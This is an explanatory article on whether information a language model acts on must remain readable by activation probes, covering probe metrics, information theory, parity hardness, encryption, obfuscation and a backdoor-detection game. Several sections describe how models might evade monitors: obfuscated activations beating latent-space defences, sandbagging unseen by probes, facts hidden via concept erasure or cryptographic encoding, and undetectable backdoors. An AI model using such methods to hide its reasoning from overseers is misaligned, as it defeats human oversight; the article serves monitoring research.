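# Whether behaviour-relevant information must remain decodable from a model's activations

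## What it means for information to be decodable

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, the network computes long lists of numbers called activations from the input text, and any information it uses in that choice must pass through them. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to read properties of the text or of the model's behaviour from these activations. Belinkov (2021) traces this method back to 2015 in *Probing Classifiers*. Nobody has settled whether such reading must always be possible, and a model might act on information that observers have no usable way to read from its activations.

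The question matters in practice because developers now use probes to safeguard deployed models, including Google's Gemini (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Another common safeguard, reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, has become less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in that reasoning.

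### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that consist of a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as a numerical encoding of the token. Every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. The additions come from two kinds of component: attention, which mainly moves information from one token position to another, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. If h(L) stands for the residual stream after layer L, then, leaving aside a rescaling step,

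h(L) = h(0) + [attention(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [attention(L) + MLP(L)].

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream as a shared channel through which the model's components exchange information. What an early layer writes can persist for many layers, whether or not anything later reads it. The stream therefore holds much more than the next token. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reviews earlier probing work that recovered sentence structure, factual associations and even the correct answer in cases where the model went on to give a wrong one.

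### How a probe is trained and scored

To build a probe, researchers gather labelled texts, such as prompts marked by whether they ask for help with a cyberattack. They run the texts through the model and record the activations at one layer (Kramár and colleagues use one from the middle of the network). They then adjust the probe's weights, leaving the model unchanged, until the probe's output matches the labels as closely as possible.

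A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. Suppose an activation has only three numbers, 0.5, −1.2 and 2.0, and training has produced the weights 1.0, 0.5 and 1.5 with an offset of −2. The sum is 0.5 − 0.6 + 3.0 − 2 = 0.9, which the standard logistic function converts into a score of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. A nonlinear probe puts the activation through a small neural network instead, and can pick up combinations that no weighted sum captures. Since a text has many tokens, the probe also needs a rule for merging their scores. Some probes average the scores, while others take the maximum so that a short harmful passage in a long document can still produce a high score.

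The operator then picks a threshold above which the monitor raises a flag. Harmless traffic usually far outnumbers harmful traffic, so even a low false positive rate can produce many false flags. At a rate of 1%, a million harmless conversations produce ten thousand. A useful measure is therefore recall at 1% false positives, the share of harmful conversations that the monitor catches when its threshold flags at most 1% of the harmless ones. The more familiar AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

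AUROC and recall at a fixed false-positive rate can differ widely. For example, a probe might score 200 harmless conversations and 5 harmful ones, with the harmful ones outscored by 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7 harmless conversations respectively. The probe then orders 20 of the 5 × 200 = 1,000 possible pairs wrongly, which gives an AUROC of 0.98. But a 1% false-positive rate allows only two harmless conversations to be flagged, and at that threshold the probe catches one of the five harmful ones, a recall of 20%. Recall rises to 60% at a 2% false-positive rate and to 100% at 5%.

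Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) found almost exactly this pattern in *AgentDecept*, a test of whether AI agents report truthfully on tasks they have carried out. Their linear probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 18.9% of the 37 deceptive runs at a 1% false-positive rate, 56.8% at 2% and all of them at 5%. They counted false positives per turn but recall per whole run, and they took the activations from a second model that reread the transcripts. The figures therefore illustrate the gap between AUROC and recall at low false-positive rates better than they show how well a probe can detect deception from the deceiving model's own activations.

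### The question and the choice of decoder

A model's behaviour depends on a fact if changing only that fact would change what the model does. When behaviour depends on a fact in this way, must some feasible monitor be able to read that fact from the activations? A monitor here is any procedure that reads activations while the model is in use and raises a flag. It is feasible if people could build and run it with realistic data, computing power and knowledge of what to look for.

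*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes models that learned to keep a secret word out of their output, as players do in Taboo. Their hints depend on the word, so the models use information that they never state. When these models were cooperating and giving hints, an activation oracle, a second language model trained to answer questions about activations, named the exact word in 93% of cases. Recovery was harder with a stricter set of models. The result shows that information missing from a model's output can still be decodable from its activations, but it concerns one kind of secret and one kind of decoder.

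Whether information is decodable depends on the kind of decoder. Suppose a model stores a fact in two numbers, each either +1 or −1, with equal signs for "true" and opposite signs for "false", and that all four combinations are equally common. Any weighted sum of the two numbers is distributed symmetrically around zero for both the true and the false cases, so no linear probe gets an AUROC above 0.5. A decoder that multiplies the numbers recovers the fact without error. "Decodable" therefore has a definite meaning only when the class of decoders and the data they may be trained on are specified.

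A fixed probe, which is trained once and not updated as the model changes, is the weakest monitor of interest. It can stop working even without any concealment. *The Obfuscation Atlas* reports that representations drifted enough during reinforcement learning (training by reward) to escape a deception detector, whether or not the training penalised the model for triggering it.

Builders can correct for drift by refitting the probe on the current model's activations on everyday text with known labels, such as openly true and openly false statements. This works if the representation has changed in the same way across all text, but fails if the model encodes the fact differently when concealing it than it does on ordinary text.

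A probe refitted on labelled activations avoids that failure if the labelled examples include moments when the model is concealing the information. Experimenters who planted a secret in a model can label those moments because they know when the model is using it, but someone monitoring a deployed model for secrets that nobody planted doesn't know which moments to label.

The loosest standard allows any decoder, however large or well informed. Behaviour-relevant information meets this standard almost automatically, because the model's own later layers are a decoder that turns the activations into behaviour that depends on that information. A strong outside decoder can also work out the information for itself. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that a language model that describes another model's activations can reconstruct the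 original prompt from them and answer from the reconstructed text. When a decoder does this, its success reveals little about what the monitored model had worked out.

A suitable decoder can exist even if nobody is able to find it. For example, the right weights for a probe may exist but be impossible to find without labelled examples. A "feasible" decoder must therefore be feasible to find as well as to run.

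### What a monitor is for

People build monitors to read different things. In the word game, one monitor might predict the model's next output (the next hint), while another might read a fact the model is using (the secret word). A more ambitious monitor would read the model's reason for acting (whatever makes it withhold the word).

The case for decodability is strongest for the model's output, because the activations must ultimately determine it. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained linear probes on the residual stream to predict when a model with a planted hidden goal was about to act on it, and reached an AUROC above 0.99. Their training examples were generic pairs, such as a question about doing something dangerous with the answers "yes" and "no", and contained no information about the planted behaviour. Such a probe can warn that the model is about to act on the goal, but it does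 not show which fact triggered the behaviour.

The reasons for an output are harder to decode, partly because the same output can have several possible reasons. A model may give a wrong answer on a capability test because it doesn't know the right one, or because it is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Sometimes the activations may not contain a reason at all. FAR.AI's Deception Team (2026) points out in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that a model could learn to answer "No" by reflex to the question "Are you misaligned?" without needing to represent the truth it is denying.

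A probe can also appear to detect a model's reason when it is only detecting text about that reason. In *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, probes for sandbagging had an AUROC of 0.89 when the text, such as the instructions or the written reasoning, could reveal the behaviour. The AUROC was 0.51, about chance, on models that had learned to sandbag without mentioning it in their text.

### Present, decodable and used

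Information about a fact is present in the activations if they vary statistically with the fact. Mutual information measures this dependence, and Belinkov notes that training a probe can be seen as estimating it. The information is decodable if decoders of a stated class can recover it, and the amount they can extract is called usable information. The information is used if changing it inside the model would change the model's behaviour.

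Plenty of decodable information plays no part in the behaviour at issue. In a forum post, *An experiment on hidden cognition*, a linear probe detected a trigger condition in users' messages with 74% accuracy before the author had trained the model to act on that condition. Belinkov reviews a more controlled experiment, in which he and two colleagues trained models on data where a linguistic property never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations.

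A probe with enough capacity can memorise its training examples, so high accuracy sometimes reflects what the probe learned rather than what the activations encode. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang proposed training the same probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real task. Belinkov notes that linear probes tend to do well on this measure and nonlinear ones poorly. Stronger decoders might detect more elaborate encodings, but their successes are harder to interpret. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a probe's failure is poor evidence that the information is absent, because researchers may have chosen the wrong kind of probe.

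Showing that a model uses information takes an intervention. If w is the list of weights in a linear probe, one can replace each activation h by

h − (h·w / w·w) w,

which removes exactly the component that the probe reads, and then watch whether the behaviour changes. In a variant called activation patching, researchers copy that component from a run where the fact holds into a run where it does not. If the output shifts towards the first run, the model uses what the probe reads. A null result from erasure is weaker. Barez and colleagues warn that the model may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same behaviour by another route, and that erasure can leave traces behind or damage neighbouring concepts. An experiment that bears on the question about feasible monitors has to establish both halves: that the behaviour depends on the fact, and that a stated class of monitor can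 or cannot read it.

### Three answers

One answer is that information a model uses must stay readable. FAR.AI's team argues that a deceptive model has to represent its deception somewhere. Keeping a story consistent across many situations, and deceiving only when detection is unlikely, probably requires a strong internal record of the truth and of the fact that the model is concealing it. The architecture lends this some support. Every attention head and MLP begins by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, the same operation a linear probe performs, so any information later layers use must be in a form they can extract. But those layers then combine the sums nonlinearly over many steps, so they can recover facts that a linear probe can't, such as one encoded in whether two values have the same sign. The team acknowledges that linear probes extract only what the model represents linearly,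 and that a probe can pick up the wrong representation.

Others think that a model could use a fact and hide it from every monitor that people could feasibly build. Encryption shows how this is conceivable, since a ciphertext and its key together determine a message, but reading the message without the key can take more computing power than anyone has. If one part of a model wrote a fact into the residual stream in scrambled form and a later part unscrambled it, a probe placed between them might do no better than chance. One objection is that whoever runs the monitor also has the model's weights, which must contain the key. Whether the fact stays hidden then depends largely on whether having the weights is enough to find the key. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that deliberate evasion can defeat leading existing monitors,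 but that it lowered the model's performance on a complex task.

The remaining answer builds on that drop in performance: a model can hide information, but doing so makes it less capable. FAR.AI's team calls internal representations load-bearing. The team argues that entirely new ones are difficult to learn late in training, and that suppressing existing ones tends to hurt the model's abilities. Training that rewards performance will tend to work against concealment if hiding information hurts performance a lot, but it offers little protection if the loss is small or shrinks as models grow. Hiding a single yes-or-no fact may also hurt performance far less than hiding a long plan.

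The answers conflict less than they seem to, because each is most plausible for a different kind of monitor. Information can plainly be hidden from a fixed probe, but a decoder with no limits could still read it almost by definition. The disagreement is about the probes in between, which builders can refit on the current model but may have to train without labels from the moments that matter.

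## What information theory guarantees

The strongest argument that used information must stay readable comes from information theory, and it makes no assumption about how a model represents anything. Its starting point is mutual information. For a fact Z, such as whether the user is a child, and activations H,

I(Z;H) = entropy(Z) − entropy(Z given H).

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A yes-or-no fact that is equally likely to be true or false has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information between that fact and the activations is one bit if the activations determine the fact, and zero if the two are statistically independent.

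### The data processing inequality

If Z can affect the output Y only through H, then

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;H).

The data processing inequality implies that the activations H contain at least as much information about a fact Z as the output reveals, provided the output depends on Z only through H. This is because processing H can lose information about Z but cannot add any. In a transformer, the condition holds when H is the residual stream after some layer at every token position, because the later layers receive nothing else. It fails when H is the output of a single component, such as one MLP, because information about Z can bypass that component through the residual stream.

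Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, write the chain for a language model as fact, prompt, activations, answer. They call I(Z;H) the available information and I(Z;Y) the used information, and they bound the used information from the model's error rate. If the fact is equally likely to take any of M values and the answer is wrong with probability ε, then

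I(Z;Y) ≥ log₂ M − h(ε) − ε log₂(M − 1),

where h(ε) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability ε. For a yes-or-no fact that the answer gets wrong 10% of the time, the bound is 1 − 0.47 − 0 = 0.53 bits. Every complete layer must hold at least that much about the fact.

The argument applies only to facts that vary from text to text. A hidden goal in a model's weights is the same for every text, so its entropy is zero, and so is its mutual information with anything. The goal does vary if the model is drawn at random from a collection in which only some models have it. But the goal then affects the weights of the later layers as well as H, so it can influence the output without passing through H. For example, an early layer might hold no trace of a secret word that only later weights contain.

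### The remaining layers as a decoder

The inequality shows that the information exists but doesn't give a method for extracting it. A monitor can extract anything the output reveals by running a copy of the layers after H. Anyone with the weights already has this decoder and knows its size, which shrinks as H is taken from later layers. After a transformer's last layer, the decoder consists of a rescaling step, one weighted sum for each vocabulary token, and a choice among the tokens.

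Belrose and colleagues (2023) use the same reasoning in reverse in *LEACE*, a study of how to remove a concept from activations. If no decoder in some class can predict Z from the activations better than a constant guess, the model cannot be using Z, provided the class is expressive enough relative to the model. Linear probes rarely meet this condition because the later layers are nonlinear.

In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers who want to measure how much information a component could extract from its input should build a probe with exactly the same form as that component. They did this for attention heads. They estimated that an average English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its own grammatical structure. From the best layer of BERT, an older language model, a probe shaped like an attention head extracted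 28.0 of those bits, while a more constrained probe modelled on earlier work extracted 23. These figures describe what a head could extract after suitable training. BERT's actual attention heads computed nothing that closely resembled the grammatical structure, so it remained open whether the model used the information at all.

A copy of the remaining layers predicts the output but does not show why the model produces it.

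### When the output does not reveal the reason

Suppose Z and R are independent facts about a text, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and a model answers "yes" when their product Z·R is +1. Changing Z alone always changes the answer Y, so the behaviour depends on Z. Knowing only Y doesn't help anyone guess Z, so I(Z;Y) is zero and the inequality doesn't guarantee that a layer carries any information about Z. A layer that held only the product could produce the behaviour, but no decoder could predict Z from it better than chance.

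Belrose and colleagues treat mutual information between a concept and the model's outputs as a necessary condition for the model to use the concept. This example is an exception, although the condition holds once R is known, because the answer then determines Z. A monitor that reads both the text and the activations may therefore succeed where one that reads only the activations must fail.

Most behaviour gives only partial information about the reasons for it. Suppose a model refuses a request if either of two independent conditions holds, and each holds half the time. Learning whether the model refused gives an average of 0.31 bits about each condition. The inequality therefore guarantees only 0.31 bits about each, and a layer that kept only the decision would satisfy it. The residual stream often retains what earlier layers wrote, but the inequality does not require it to.

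A layer can also contain far more information than the output shows. Karim and colleagues gave models prompts that assigned different values to two names, separated by long stretches of filler text, and then asked for the first value. When Qwen2.5-3B chose the wrong value, a linear probe on the final layer could still identify the right one 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. A monitor that only reran the model's last step would have reproduced the wrong answer. The task was artificial, and the researchers knew the list of candidate values, which made it easier to train a probe than it would be for an unknown fact. Still, the experiment shows that a probe can sometimes decode a model's activations better than the model's own remaining computation does.

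### One token position and the whole layer

The inequality covers all the activations in a layer, whereas a probe usually reads one token position at a time. Suppose a fact Z is either +1 or −1, and a model stores a random sign R at one position and the product Z·R at another. Each stored number is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever the value of Z, so neither position alone contains any information about Z, although the two together determine it. Averaging or taking the maximum of scores from probes at the separate positions does not reliably recover Z, because Z depends on the product of the two numbers. An attention head in a later layer can bring both numbers to one position, where an MLP can multiply them to recover Z.

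Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost never produce identical activations at the last token position. The proof applies to the kind of transformer behind current chatbots, with smooth components, randomly chosen starting weights and standard gradient training. In principle, the activations at the last position alone therefore identify the entire prompt and every fact it determines. The researchers also compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with identical activations.

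Different activations may still be hard to tell apart in practice. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for the closest pair of prompts were only 0.001 apart. The differences between texts where Z holds and texts where it doesn't may also follow no pattern that a probe could learn from examples.

Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that recovers the prompt exactly from the activations at all positions. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the activations there, then moves on to the second token, and so on. On GPT-2 Small, the algorithm recovered prompts of 20 tokens without error in an average of 28 seconds. The researchers left efficient recovery from the last position alone to future work.

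*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) found evidence of a practical limit. In Llama 3.2-1B, the estimated entropy of the activations at one position rose as the preceding text grew longer, then levelled off. The paper attributes this to the layer discarding or distorting the excess information. This result is compatible with the proof, because the proof applies to arbitrarily small differences between activations, which an estimate with limited resolution misses.

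### Facts the model has not yet worked out

A layer can also satisfy the inequality before the model has computed the fact. Suppose a prompt contains two large numbers and the model's behaviour depends on whether their sum is divisible by seven. An early layer that encodes both numbers contains all the information about the answer before any part of the network has added them, so a probe on that layer would have to do the arithmetic itself.

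The same reasoning applies to the input text. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) assumed that BERT produces different activations for every sentence, and proved that these activations then contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence does. BERT computes the activations from the sentence, so they cannot add information, and none is lost because one could in principle recover the sentence from them. Nikolaou and colleagues later proved a property similar to the one assumed here for current models.

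The claim that activations contain some piece of information is therefore weak, because it holds for every fact that the text determines, whether or not the model uses it. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues also covers networks with random starting weights, so the claim holds even for a model that has learned nothing. Pimentel and colleagues (2020) concluded that researchers should focus on how easily a decoder can extract information.

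Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a way to separate what a model has worked out from what the text gives away. He compares a probe's score with a floor, which is the score achievable from a few simple features of the input, and a ceiling, which is the best score achievable from the whole input. The useful quantity is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

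In one of Garg's experiments, small transformers had to combine the results of several scientific studies. When the data changed, the score of a probe for an intermediate quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data contained less information. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the share of the range between them that the probe recovered rose from 78% to 82%. Garg also re-examined four well-known claims that language models represent geography, the state of a board game, truth and the demographics of their users. Some claims held up, but for others the text itself largely explained the results.

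Whether a model has combined information into a conclusion at a given layer may depend on the layer's depth. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the middle layers show the strongest signs of combining information from several sources, while the outer layers mostly preserve information and pass it along. This fits the common practice of probing near the middle of the network.

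### Usable information

Mutual information allows for every possible decoder, including ones that nobody could run. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace it with a quantity that depends on a stated class of decoders, V. Each decoder q assigns probabilities to the possible values of Z, and its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value. The usable information is the reduction in the lowest achievable average loss when the decoders may read H:

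I_V(H → Z) = min E[−log₂ q(Z)] − min E[−log₂ q(Z | H)].

Both minimums are over the decoders in V, and E is the average over cases. The first term is the loss of the best guess made without the activations. V must include decoders that ignore H, so that the result is never negative. If V contains every possible decoder, the formula gives ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, it gives the information a linear probe can extract, which can be close to zero even for a fact that the activations fully determine.

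Computation can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with a public key. Someone with unlimited computing power could recover the original text, so the encrypted and original versions have the same mutual information with any fact about the contents. For decoders that can read ordinary language but cannot break ciphers, though, the encrypted version contains almost no usable information, and decrypting it creates a great deal. A network's layers have a similar effect when they turn two numbers into a sum, or an image's pixels into a label.

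The data processing inequality therefore fails for usable information. A fact can be plain in the output even though a linear probe on an earlier layer could extract nothing about it. The inequality holds again if the class of decoders for H includes every procedure that runs the remaining layers and then applies a decoder from the original class to the output. Including those procedures satisfies the proviso in *LEACE* about a sufficiently expressive class, but it lets the monitor do all of the model's remaining computation.

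Researchers can also decode the activations of earlier layers with the model's own output step, the part that normally produces the final output. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) does this at each layer and measures usable information as the amount by which the question improves the prediction of a given answer. The paper adds up these amounts over several layers because the evidence can rise and fall with depth. A low value at one layer may mean only that the information is not yet, or no longer, in a form that the output step can use.

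Pimentel and colleagues (2020) show that the entropy of Z minus a probe's average loss is a lower bound on the mutual information between Z and the activations. If a probe for a one-bit fact has an average loss of 0.3 bits on new data, the activations contain at least 0.7 bits about that fact. A probe's poor performance doesn't set an upper limit on how much information the activations contain. Xu and colleagues show that usable information is easier to estimate from a sample than mutual information, and that for linear decoders their bound on the estimation error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. Larger classes of decoders can extract more information but tend to need more data, which matters when labelled examples of concealment are scarce.

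### Two numbers that defeat a linear probe

The facts Z and R from the earlier example show how far the different measures can diverge. Suppose now that one position holds both R and Z·R, so that a single probe can read the equal or opposite signs that encode Z. A line drawn by hand, which predicts Z = +1 when the sum of the two numbers minus 1 is positive, gives these results:

| Z | First number, R | Second number, Z·R | Sum minus 1 | Prediction from the line | Product of the two numbers |
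|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 (right) | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −1 (wrong) | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 (right) | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 (right) | −1 |

The product gives Z exactly, since R·(Z·R) = Z·R² = Z, so the mutual information is one bit. The line is right in three cases out of four. Yet logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, does no better than a constant guess. It converts the score into a probability and minimises the average loss, which is 1 bit for a guess of 50%. The scores in the table give an average loss of 1.44 bits, because the probe gives the true answer in the second row a probability of only 5%. No choice of weights gets the loss below 1 bit, so training sets both weights to zero.

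The line becomes useful if the builder records how often Z is +1 on each side. Z is always +1 above the line and is +1 a third of the time below it. Predicting with those frequencies extracts 0.31 bits, but the jump in probability at the line makes the decoder nonlinear. The line is also useful for monitoring despite its AUROC of 0.5, because it flags half of the cases where Z is +1 with no false positives.

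A theorem by Belrose and colleagues explains why logistic regression fails. Linear predictors gain nothing over a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of Z. In the example, both averages are (0, 0). The theorem covers all convex losses, where the loss of an average prediction is never greater than the average of the separate losses. Replacing every activation with the average for its value of Z therefore cannot increase a linear predictor's loss. If those averages are all equal, the predictor then gives the same answer for every case, so a constant guess does at least as well as the original predictor. If the averages differ, adding a small weight along their difference to the best constant guess lowers the standard loss used in logistic regression.

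The theorem also shows how to hide a fact from linear probes by shifting the activations as little as possible until the averages match. Belrose and colleagues used this method to erase information about parts of speech, such as whether a word is a noun, at every layer of several language models. In LLaMA 7B, the error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. The model evidently relied on information that linear probes could read. How much it relied on this information is less certain, because an older erasure method raised the error to 3.24, apparently by also damaging other useful information.

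A linear score can still be useful when both classes have the same average. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that AUROC depends on how a score ranks pairs of cases, which the theorem does not restrict. Suppose a score is 0 for every harmless case, and for true cases it is −3 a quarter of the time and +1 otherwise. Both averages are zero, but a true case outscores a harmless one 75% of the time. A fully trained logistic probe, however, would give every case in its training data the same score, so its AUROC on that data would be exactly 0.5.

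A fact can also become linearly readable once another fact is held fixed. In the example, the second number equals Z among texts where R is +1. When He and colleagues applied *LEACE* to attributes of faces in four image models, the erased attribute likewise remained readable in every model among images that shared a second attribute. A monitor's builder could exploit this by training separate probes for different kinds of text, but would need to know which facts to hold fixed.

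The last step of a transformer can recover Z from the two numbers without any such knowledge. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) shows that a linear layer that chooses among many options can reveal what a two-way linear probe cannot. Suppose the tokens "yes" and "sure" have the output weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while "no" and "never" have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The token whose weights match the activation's pair of numbers gets the highest score, so the model says "yes" or "sure" when Z is +1 and "no" or "never" when Z is −1.

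Such a code needs a value of R that looks random to the monitor. But a transformer would have to compute R from the text by fixed rules, and a monitor that applied the same rules could undo the code. Belrose and colleagues note that a cryptographic code could still be infeasible to read under standard assumptions about computational difficulty.

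## What cryptography and learning theory allow

Anyone who can work out the rule behind the two-number code can decode it. Cryptographers build codes that have a short, fast decoder which nobody without the key could find in a realistic time. If a model stored a fact this way, it would satisfy the data processing inequality, but no feasible monitor could decode the fact. The formula for usable information takes the best decoder in a class whether or not anyone could find it, so it does not capture this problem.

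### Parity

Suppose an activation contains d numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a fact Z is the product of the numbers at a secret set of positions S. If −1 means a bit is on, Z is +1 when an even number of the bits in S are on and −1 when an odd number are. Computer scientists call this function parity, and the two-number code is the parity of two bits. For the activation (−1, +1, −1, −1, +1) and the positions 1, 3 and 4, all three bits in S are on, so Z is −1.

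Anyone who knows S can read Z with a few multiplications, but there are 2^d possible sets, about 10³⁰ when d is 100. A set that differs from S by a single position predicts Z correctly exactly half the time, so a search can't use the accuracy of its guesses to get closer to S.

When the labels are correct, an algorithm that solves linear equations can easily find S. As Shoshani and Shamir (2025) explain in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, each labelled example gives one linear equation about which positions belong to S, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Solving a number of equations proportional to d identifies S.

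Builders normally train probes by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the average error. Shoshani and Shamir proved that a version of this method fails to teach networks with one hidden layer the parity of a chosen set S of bits (whether an odd number of them are 1), even though such a network needs only |S| + 1 hidden units to compute it exactly. At almost every setting of the weights, the slope of the error is exponentially small in |S|, so the random noise in each step swamps it. On a scale where 0 is a useless network and 1 a perfect one, the network almost certainly stays below e^(−|S|/18) throughout training, or about two billionths for 360 chosen bits, unless a quantity such as the number of steps or the network's size is exponentially large. The proof assumes standard random starting weights, and other researchers have designed contrived networks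 that can learn any parity by gradient descent.

Networks can feasibly learn parities of a few bits. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a conjecture that ordinary networks need on the order of d^(k−1) training steps to learn a parity of k bits out of d. With 1,000 bits, that means about a million steps for three chosen bits and 10²⁷ for ten. Partial results make the task much easier. In the paper's own task, a learner that sees the previous step's result has to learn a parity of two bits instead of three. A model that computed a parity in stages might leave such partial results in its activations, and a builder who knew where to look could learn the rule one stage at a time.

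The algebraic method also fails when the labels contain errors. If Z matches the parity only 90% of the time, one could pick d examples at random and hope that none has an error. With 100 bits this works about once in 38,000 attempts, which is easy for a computer, but with 1,000 bits it works less than once in 10⁴⁵ attempts. Better methods exist, but their running time still grows almost exponentially with the number of bits, and cryptographers conjecture that no efficient learner can solve the problem.

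Someone who knows S loses very little accuracy. They can read Z correctly 90% of the time from one group of bits, and 99.9% of the time by taking a majority vote over nine groups with independent errors.

### Encryption and the key in the weights

Modern encryption relies on hard problems of this kind. An encryption scheme is secure if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the encryptions of two equally long messages apart noticeably better than by guessing. The usual definition requires this even if the algorithm has seen many encryptions of messages it knows. If a model encrypted information in its activations this way, a probe trained on any feasible number of labelled activations would therefore fail to decode it, whether the probe was linear or not. Secure schemes also mix fresh random numbers into each message. A transformer would instead have to use a secret key to derive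 random-looking numbers from the text.

In 2009 Craig Gentry showed how to compute on encrypted data. His method, fully homomorphic encryption, lets anyone turn the encryptions of two numbers into an encryption of their sum or product without learning the numbers. Since any computation can be built from sums and products, a model could in principle carry out a long chain of reasoning entirely on encrypted contents, though this would take a lot of computing power.

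The result of such a computation is also encrypted, so the model must decrypt it before acting on the plain content. The objection that the weights must contain the key applies at this step, because the overseer could look for the key in the weights or place a probe after the layer where the plain content appears.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) applies this reasoning to backdoors. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on triggers, which are inputs that meet a secret condition. If the model checks the condition without outside help, any secret key it needs must be in the input, where the defender can read it, or in the weights. Random choices during text generation don't help the attacker, because the defender can reproduce any random numbers the attacker relies on.

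The objection shows only that the overseer has a program that uses the key. Extracting the key from that program may be much harder, since a network can mix it with billions of other weights. The unencrypted content also need not appear at any layer if the last part of the network turns encrypted activations directly into a token choice. Whether anyone can protect a program this way is a question about program obfuscation.

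### What obfuscation can hide

To obfuscate a program is to rewrite it so that it does the same job but its code reveals as little as possible. Ideally, someone with the code would learn no more than someone who could only run the program and see its outputs. In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for every program. Their proof uses programs that output a secret when given code that behaves as they do. Anyone with the obfuscated code can feed it to itself and get the secret, but someone who can only run the program has no such code to feed in. Some programs must therefore reveal their secrets, but the result leaves open whether a particular decryption program must.

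Barak and his colleagues also introduced a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and always give the same outputs, no efficient algorithm should be able to tell their obfuscated versions apart. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) explains that this goal would be easy to meet with unlimited computing time. An obfuscator could list all programs of that size with the same behaviour and always output the first, so both originals would become the same program.

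Doing this efficiently is much harder. In 2021 Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed a method whose security follows from well-studied assumptions, but it is efficient only in the sense that its running time does not grow exponentially. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, describe backdoors built on such methods as far from practical.

The weaker goal is still enough to hide some keys. Suppose one program contains a key, and another program of the same size gives the same outputs without containing it. Anyone who could efficiently extract the key from the obfuscated version of the first program could also distinguish it from the obfuscated version of the second, which the obfuscation is meant to prevent. So if the obfuscation is secure, having the weights is not always enough to find the key.

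### The backdoor game

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied what a defender can achieve when a backdoor becomes active. They worked at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit organisation, and defined a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function f, which answers every input with 0 or 1.
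2. Chance selects a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* that disagrees with f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must say which.

The defender gets both the function's complete code and the input, so it can compute every intermediate value. A monitor that reads activations is therefore one possible defender, and a proof that all efficient defenders fail applies to all efficient monitors of this kind.

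The trigger must be random because an attacker who could choose it would always win. The attacker could take two functions that almost always agree, call either one the original, and use an input where the functions disagree as the trigger, so that nothing would distinguish the backdoored function from the ordinary one.

How well the defender can do depends on the class of functions from which the attacker may choose. Its VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. A defender with unlimited computing time can win with probability

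max(½, 1 − c · VC · ε),

where c stands for a factor that stays between two fixed constants. The defender is thus nearly certain to win when ε is much smaller than 1/VC, and may do no better than guess when it is much larger. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* notes that the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters. For a network with a billion parameters, the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one input in a billion.

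The defender wins by predicting what the ordinary function would have answered. The defender records the given function's answers on a small random sample, learns a new function from them, and applies it to the suspicious input. The sample is small enough that it will probably miss the inputs where f and f\* disagree, so the new function tends to behave like f. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes the majority answer, and flags the input if that answer differs from the given function's.

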